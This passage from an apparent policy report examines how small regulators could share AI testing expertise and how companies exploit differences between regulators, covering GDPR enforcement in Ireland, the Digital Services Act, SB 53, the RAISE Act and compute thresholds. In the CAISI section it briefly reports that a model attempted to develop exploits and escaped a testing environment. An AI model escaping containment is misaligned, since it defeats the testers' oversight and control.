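In 1871, American insurance commissioners founded what is now the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which writes model rules that each state can adopt, amend or ignore. In December 2023 the association adopted a model bulletin instructing insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, and about half the states have since issued it. In 2026 a dozen states began testing a common set of questions for examining how insurers use AI.

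The association also employs specialists who, at a state's request, review the predictive models insurers use to set prices. They send the state a technical report, and the state decides under its own law whether to accept the prices. A small state can therefore have a model reviewed without hiring someone who understands machine learning. The reviews depend on insurers' confidential data, which state laws allow commissioners to share with the association.

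A similar office for hiring software would spare regulators in Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut from each learning the same products. But insurance had some advantages, because commissioners in every state do nearly the same job and insurers must file information with them before or soon after changing their prices. Employers file nothing with most labour departments, so the office would need new state laws requiring employers or software companies to hand over their data.

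### Hiring private auditors

Governments can also license private firms to do the technical work. Trahan's office argues that such firms are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technologies as the developers. They can also pay market salaries, which removes one obstacle that CAISI faces. Judging a dozen audit firms takes fewer experts than judging every new model, but it still takes some, and licensing firms doesn't create new experts. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as thinner than the AI Office's own small unit. The six companies in the White House Accord promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but no state or federal agency has licensed a firm yet.

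Some of the scarce firms also depend on the industry. Scale AI was CAISI's partner for DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale sells data and tests to AI developers, and Meta has owned almost half of it since 2025. This conflict of interest is tolerable for a test that other scientists can inspect, but it would matter much more if Scale had to decide in private whether one of Meta's models was safe. Bullock's objection to the Illinois audits, that developers will pick the most lenient firm, is strongest where an audit stays confidential and no official can repeat it.

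Regulators could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and billing the developer. New York already does part of this. Large developers must register with its Department of Financial Services before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, renew the registration every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). If the new office had ten people at IFP's rates, it would cost about $4.5 million a year. Six developers sharing the bill equally would each pay about $760,000, or 0.15 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that the law could cover. A developer that does not pay owes an additional $1,000 a day. This penalty is weak, but developers would gain little by refusing to pay.

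Fees solve the funding problem but not the shortage of experts. New York could still use them to hire outside experts for particular questions, as the Dutch or Luxembourg authorities can through the EU panel. The New York office may also pass incident reports and risk summaries to other public bodies. A state with no specialists could ask New York to explain a report instead of hiring someone to read the few that arrive each year.

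### Secrecy and the centre's goodwill

Small regulators could borrow test results more cheaply than other expertise, because the tests have already been run. CAISI and the British institute have a formal agreement to share research and tests. In July 2026 they jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to the Commerce Department about CAISI, reports that the same model escaped from a testing environment in August. A state that had received the July result would have had some warning before its own agencies tried the model.

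However, CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June after an instruction from the administration. The British institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, but it still publishes many findings. Transformer notes that documents accompanying recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. For now, Californian officials can probably learn more about models developed in their state from the British institute than from CAISI.

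The federal drafts would let state attorneys general ask for developers' confidential reports and audits, but these are useful only if their offices can interpret them. Each office may need one or two people who know what a good test looks like, even if no state ever runs one. That is a realistic number to recruit and train. If CAISI were willing, it could lend staff to the states or teach theirs.

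CAISI's position has been unstable. In April the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of CAISI's parent agency has been acting director since then. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report to the White House informally. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or hold back findings to suit the industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money, which it has lacked. Even if they are right, a state in a dispute with the administration cannot rely on help from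 an office that answers to the White House.

States could protect themselves by setting up their own shared laboratory. If ten states split the cost of the 40-person team, each would pay about $1.8 million a year, which most could afford. They would still need access to the models, which developers grant voluntarily to a few governments that they trust or that have power over them. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law gives a state the right to demand access. California's November recommendations would require independent testing during a model's development. If the legislature adopts them, the other nine states might borrow from California.

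## Do companies exploit differences between regulators?

If nine states relied on California's tests of frontier models, they would also depend on developers staying under California's jurisdiction. A company that dislikes a regulator can change where it is based, what it builds or where it sells. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business to fall under a more lenient regulator or rule. Whether it works depends on how the rule is written.

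| What the company does | Rule it can escape | Rule it cannot escape |
|---|---|---|
| Moves its headquarters | One that covers companies based in a place | One that covers whatever is sold there |
| Picks its lead regulator | One that gives the whole case to the company's home authority | One that lets every authority act in its own territory |
| Stays under a threshold | One that begins at a fixed size | One that lets the regulator add smaller firms or models |
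| Withholds a product from one market | One on what companies sell there | One on how a company based there trains its models |

### The race to the bottom

The idea of a race to the bottom became prominent in American company law. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of attracting companies by writing laws that favored managers over shareholders. Supporters of national environmental standards made a similar argument about pollution.

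Suppose two states want the same AI laboratory, which would bring its host $50 million a year in wages and taxes. A lenient safety rule would save the company $20 million a year and cause residents $30 million a year in expected harm. If only one state offers the lenient rule, it attracts the laboratory and gains $20 million a year, the $50 million in wages and taxes minus the $30 million in harm. If both offer it, the laboratory goes wherever it would have gone anyway, and residents there bear $30 million in expected harm to save the company $20 million.

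Richard Revesz, a law professor, attacked this reasoning in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), drawing on a model by Oates and Robert Schwab. A state in this position could instead attract the laboratory with a $20 million tax cut, which would be worth as much to the company as the lenient rule and cost residents $10 million less. A sensible state would therefore keep the strict rule and compete on tax. The Chinese cities that pay companies for getting models approved compete in much the same way. Revesz added that if Washington stopped states from competing over pollution rules, they would compete over something else, such as worker safety.

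The argument depends on the harm falling within the host state. If the laboratory is building a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and only a tenth of the $30 million in harm would fall on the host state, leniency costs its residents $3 million and the tax cut costs them $20 million, so the state will choose leniency. Revesz accepted that such spillovers can justify central rules.

Other critics doubted that states calculate so carefully. A governor gets credit for a new campus immediately, while the harm may appear years later. When the law professor Kirsten Engel surveyed state officials in the 1990s, many said that worry about losing industry had affected environmental decisions. This is good evidence that officials fear relocation, though it is weaker evidence that companies actually move.

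### When the strict rule spreads

Strict rules sometimes spread beyond the places that impose them. David Vogel, a political scientist, called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's car-emission standards. Carmakers needed California's buyers, and once they had built cleaner cars they had less reason to oppose the same standard elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor, described a Brussels effect in 2012, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide even though nobody outside the EU requires it. Bradford's conditions for this include a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, customers who will not move away to avoid them, and a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in several.

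Training a frontier model costs so much that developers have a strong reason to use the same model in every country. They can often vary what they add after training, though. A developer can put a filter on its chatbot in one country and leave it off in another, so one country's strict rule on chatbot answers might not change the answers people get elsewhere.

One large state can therefore set a bad rule for everybody as easily as a good one. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest that Congress should override an outlier state only when its rule is flawed and likely to become the national standard in practice. They also describe how small states can adopt strict rules without acting alone. In 2013 and 2014, Connecticut and Maine passed laws requiring labels on genetically modified food, to take effect only if enough other states passed similar laws.

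### Ireland and the one-stop shop

The best-documented test of whether companies exploit such differences is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018. Under its "one-stop shop", a company that handles personal data across borders answers mainly to the lead authority in the country of its main establishment. Authorities in other countries can object to its draft decisions. If the authorities cannot settle the dispute, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, takes a binding vote.

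Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft all have European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads their cases. *Majority of data watchdog’s GDPR decisions since 2018 overruled, report finds* (Ní Aodha) cites a 2023 finding that eight companies accounted for 87 per cent of the cross-border complaints the commission received.

Most of these companies came to Ireland before 2018 for its low corporate tax and access to the EU market, so few can have chosen it for its data regulator. But several later put an Irish subsidiary in charge of European users' data. France was able to fine Google €50 million in January 2019, about eight months after the first complaints, because Google's Irish office did not yet control the data involved. Google's Irish company took over responsibility the next day, as Google had announced before the fine. TikTok set up its European base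 in Ireland while the Dutch authority was investigating it. The Dutch fined TikTok €750,000 in 2021 for one violation that had already ended, but had to leave the rest of the case to Ireland.

In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. It had the power to do so because OpenAI had no base in the EU. OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks, then restored access after making changes. In February 2024 it made its Irish company responsible for European users, and the Italian authority later passed its remaining questions to Ireland's regulator.

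Ireland has imposed large fines but collected them slowly. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the total at about €4.5 billion by September 2026, of which companies had paid barely €20 million. The table combines the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a list last updated in April, with later news about Google.

| Company and subject | Decision | Fine | Status |
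|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, data transfers to the US | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Under appeal |
| TikTok, data transfers to China | April 2025 | €530 million | Under appeal |
| Instagram, teenagers' contact details | September 2022 | €405 million | Under appeal |
| Google, location data | September 2026 | €403 million | Under challenge |
| Facebook, records of data breaches | March 2022 | €17 million | Paid |

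Under Irish law a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. According to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026), companies had gone to court over 13 of the commission's 15 decisions against large technology firms.

### Soft or slow?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights group, has been the commission's most persistent critic. In 2021 it counted 164 cases of European significance that Ireland was leading, 98 per cent of them unresolved, as ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* reported. ICCL's *5 years* (2023) found that other countries' authorities had voted down 67 per cent of Ireland's decisions in EU cases because they wanted tougher action. Newspapers quoted ICCL's earlier figure of 75 per cent, which it corrected. ICCL's *Statement on remarks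 by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023) adds that only one other country had ever lost such a vote, and only once. Ireland had proposed no fine in the Meta case that ended with a fine of €1.2 billion.

Helen Dixon, who ran the commission until 2024, replied that most of the fines it proposed had gone through unchanged and that other authorities' input was "a form of shared decision making". In the Meta case, Dixon said, the order to stop sending data to the United States mattered more than any fine, according to Silicon Republic's *Helen Dixon calls criticism of DPC ‘misplaced’* (2023). Both sides' figures can be right, since one decision may contain several fines and the Board may change only one point. Dixon later said that no government body had ever pressured the office over its investigations, and that academic research contradicted the view that Ireland was a soft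 regulator, although the system was slow (Law Society of Ireland's *EU data meetings sometimes ‘politicised’* (2025)).

There is stronger evidence that Ireland's Data Protection Commission is slow than that it is lenient. National authorities across Europe issued €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, according to the European Data Protection Board's *EDPB annual report 2025*. Ireland issued €531 million of that, or 46 per cent, nearly all of it from TikTok. The commission can also be firm before a product launches. In June 2023 Google postponed its chatbot Bard in the EU after the commission said that it had not received enough information, and launched it a month later with more privacy controls.

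Delay is worth a lot to a company, though. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened its inquiry into Google's processing of location data in February 2020 and announced the €403 million fine 79 months later. Google challenged the fine in court that November (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). If Google pays in early 2028, it could have covered the whole fine by investing €218 million at 8 per cent a year when the inquiry began.

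Other authorities have limited ways to speed things up. They can vote down a draft decision, but only after the lead authority has written one. They can also act alone in an emergency. Norway did this in 2023 when it banned Meta's behavioural advertising for three months, and the Board then had Ireland extend the ban across Europe. The Board has also ordered Ireland to open new investigations into Meta. According to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*, the commission challenged that order in the EU's General Court and lost, and 53 cross-border inquiries were still open at the end of 2025.

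A staff shortage explains part of the delay. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 295 staff and €29 million in funding, in a year when new cases rose by 45 per cent to 16,160. The same staff now supervise how the large technology firms based in Ireland train generative AI on Europeans' data, and in 2025 the Commission opened an inquiry into X's use of personal data to train its models. Ireland, with about five million people, pays for work that protects some 450 million, so it has little reason to spend more.

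### The deadlines that begin in 2027

The EU has now changed the procedure for cross-border cases but not which authority leads them. Under the regulation in Council of the EU (2025), the authority that receives a complaint has six weeks to pass it on. The lead authority then has three months to send the other authorities a summary of the main facts, the legal issues and the likely scope of the case, and they normally have four weeks to comment. According to *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, a draft decision is due within 15 months, or 27 in exceptionally complex cases.

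The rules apply only to cases opened after 2 April 2027, so none of the existing inquiries will benefit. A lead authority that misses a deadline faces no automatic consequence, because its late decision remains valid. The privacy group noyb warned in *EU to make GDPR Procedures unworkable* (2025) that the first case might not reach a deadline until around 2030. The final deal has since shortened the waiting period, and the first draft decisions should now be due in the second half of 2028. noyb's complaint about extra paperwork still applies. Dale Sunderland, one of the three Irish commissioners, supports the reform but worries that the time limits will pull staff away from investigations his office starts itself, according to IAPP's *Ireland’s DPC commissioner says long-term effects of cross-border enforcement harmonization uncertain* (2025).

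The early summary may help more than the deadlines. Under the old procedure, an authority in Paris could discover after four years that its counterpart in Dublin had investigated the wrong question. The Paris authority will now see the plan for the investigation within months.

### Why Brussels took the largest platforms

Governments had watched the GDPR for several years by the time the EU wrote its Digital Services Act, which covers how online platforms deal with illegal content and other dangers. The Commission's 2020 proposal still left the country where a platform is based in charge, with the Commission stepping in later. France wanted countries to have more power over platforms based elsewhere, while Ireland and others defended the home-country rule. The compromise gave the Commission direct supervision of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU,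 about a tenth of its population.

The European Commission alone supervises the largest platforms' duties to assess and reduce risks to society. These platforms affect every member state, so no single country should decide how closely to supervise them. They can also bear the cost of supervision, which they cover through an annual fee to the Commission. Home countries still supervise smaller platforms.

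The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came two years after it opened the case. That was much faster than the Google inquiry in Dublin, but it is only one case, and X has challenged the fine in court.

Companies can also dispute whether they meet a threshold. Zalando, a German online shop, reported 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 31 million counted, because the rest bought goods that Zalando sold itself. The General Court rejected this argument in September 2025 because the company could not show which users had seen other sellers' offers. The messaging service Telegram put its EU users at 41 million in early 2024, and the Commission questioned the number. Because platforms count their own users, regulators need to be able to check the figures.

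The AI Act divides oversight more like the Digital Services Act than the GDPR. Developers of general-purpose models are supervised by the Commission wherever they are based, and a national authority can act against a hiring tool on its own market without waiting for the developer's home country. An AI company would gain little under either rule by moving to Dublin, though its location would still determine which authority leads its data-protection cases.

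### Threats to leave California

American companies have threatened to move when a state proposed strict AI rules. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Scott Wiener that SB 1047, which would have required audits and the ability to shut models down, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid it by moving. Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested.

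SB 53 is a weaker test because it requires less of companies, but no large developer is publicly known to have left because of it. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, this time over the state's scrutiny of the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no such plans, and the next month Sam Altman said he had told the attorney general that the company would not threaten to leave. Elon Musk did announce in 2024 that X and SpaceX would move to Texas, but he cited a California law on gender identity in schools, and he supported SB 1047.

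A company's threat to leave a state can work even if the company does not intend to move, because legislators cannot tell whether it is bluffing. Their fear of losing the industry may have contributed to the cuts in SB 53, although direct lobbying, without any threat to move, explains most of them. A developer's researchers, investors and suppliers are in the San Francisco area, and leaving them would cost far more than writing a safety framework. A company would have more reason to move work elsewhere under a law that capped automated AI research within the state, since it could escape part of the law by doing that research in Nevada.

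Companies have withheld products from places whose regulation they object to. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The EU has some 450 million people, so withholding a product from one US state should be easier. But about one in nine Americans lives in California, and a chatbot company based there would lose many customers to rivals if it blocked users in its home state.

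### New York moves to California's rule

New York shows how one state's law can weaken another's. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53, and the act was stricter than SB 53 in several respects. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its entire text with California's. Hochul and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled on a compromise that took much of its wording from California's law.

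| | RAISE as passed | After the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Allowed; the developer must report on catastrophic risk |
| Smaller models trained to imitate frontier models | Covered | Left out |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| Reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |

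This is the reverse of the California effect, since the weaker rule spread. It spread partly because it came first and companies were already preparing for it. It is less clear whether this was a race to the bottom, because New York kept its shorter deadline and Illinois later added audits to a similar text. But New York dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which was the part most likely to make a developer treat the state differently.

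### Staying under the threshold

The clearest case of a company designing around an AI threshold is Nvidia's response to US limits on chip exports. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips above certain limits on computing performance and on the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers versions with connections just slow enough to stay under the limit, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on them. The government rewrote the limits a year later.

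No developer is publicly known to have kept a model's training below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid the European or American rules. The duties are light, and a more capable model is worth far more than the cost of the paperwork. A law that required months of outside testing above 10^26 operations would give companies a much stronger reason to stay just below that threshold.

Companies would also have lawful ways to exploit differences between regulators. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model can keep much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the compute. If a company used 10^25 operations to distil a rival's model but had never trained a frontier model itself, neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act would cover it, though the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed might have.

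A company may also be able to avoid some duties by continuing to train another company's model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the company could add 1.9 × 10^25 without taking on those duties, although that is nearly twice the amount that triggers the strictest EU rules for a new model.

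Regulators can make avoidance harder. California adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by splitting into pieces that each earn less than $500 million. The Commission can also designate smaller models, if it learns of them.

### Reaching developers in other states

A state can regulate companies based elsewhere because it controls what they sell to its residents. The main limit on this authority in American law is the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts derive from Congress's power over trade between the states. It stops states from discriminating against outside businesses or burdening interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

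The Supreme Court reconsidered that limit in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in places like Iowa and North Carolina bore most of the cost. The producers, who did not claim discrimination, argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that general rule. The Court reasoned that state laws often affect people elsewhere, and that a company selling in a state must normally follow that state's rules for the product.

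The justices divided over a second test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court strikes down a law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The producers lost on this test too, by five votes to four. But five justices, including one in the majority, thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden, and six wanted to keep the test.

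SB 53 is therefore fairly safe from such a challenge, because publishing a framework costs little and doesn't favour Californian companies over outsiders. A state rule on training is more open to challenge because, as in Frazier's comparison with pig farming, its cost would fall on the whole country. The state would argue that preventing a catastrophe is worth the cost, and a court would have to weigh a large, certain cost against a small chance of an enormous loss. Some of the justices in *Ross* doubted that judges could compare such things.

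A state law is also harder to defend in court when it applies to a company with no connection to the state. New York limits its Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". California's law has no such clause, and MultiState thinks the wording could help New York defend its law. President Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department's task force to challenge state AI laws on interstate-commerce grounds, but the department did not raise those grounds in Colorado.

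Tying a rule to local sales makes it easier to defend in court but protects residents less well against the most serious risks. A developer whose model could help make pathogens could avoid a Californian rule of this kind by not selling the model in the state. Californians would lose access to the model and still be exposed to an outbreak that began with a user in another state.
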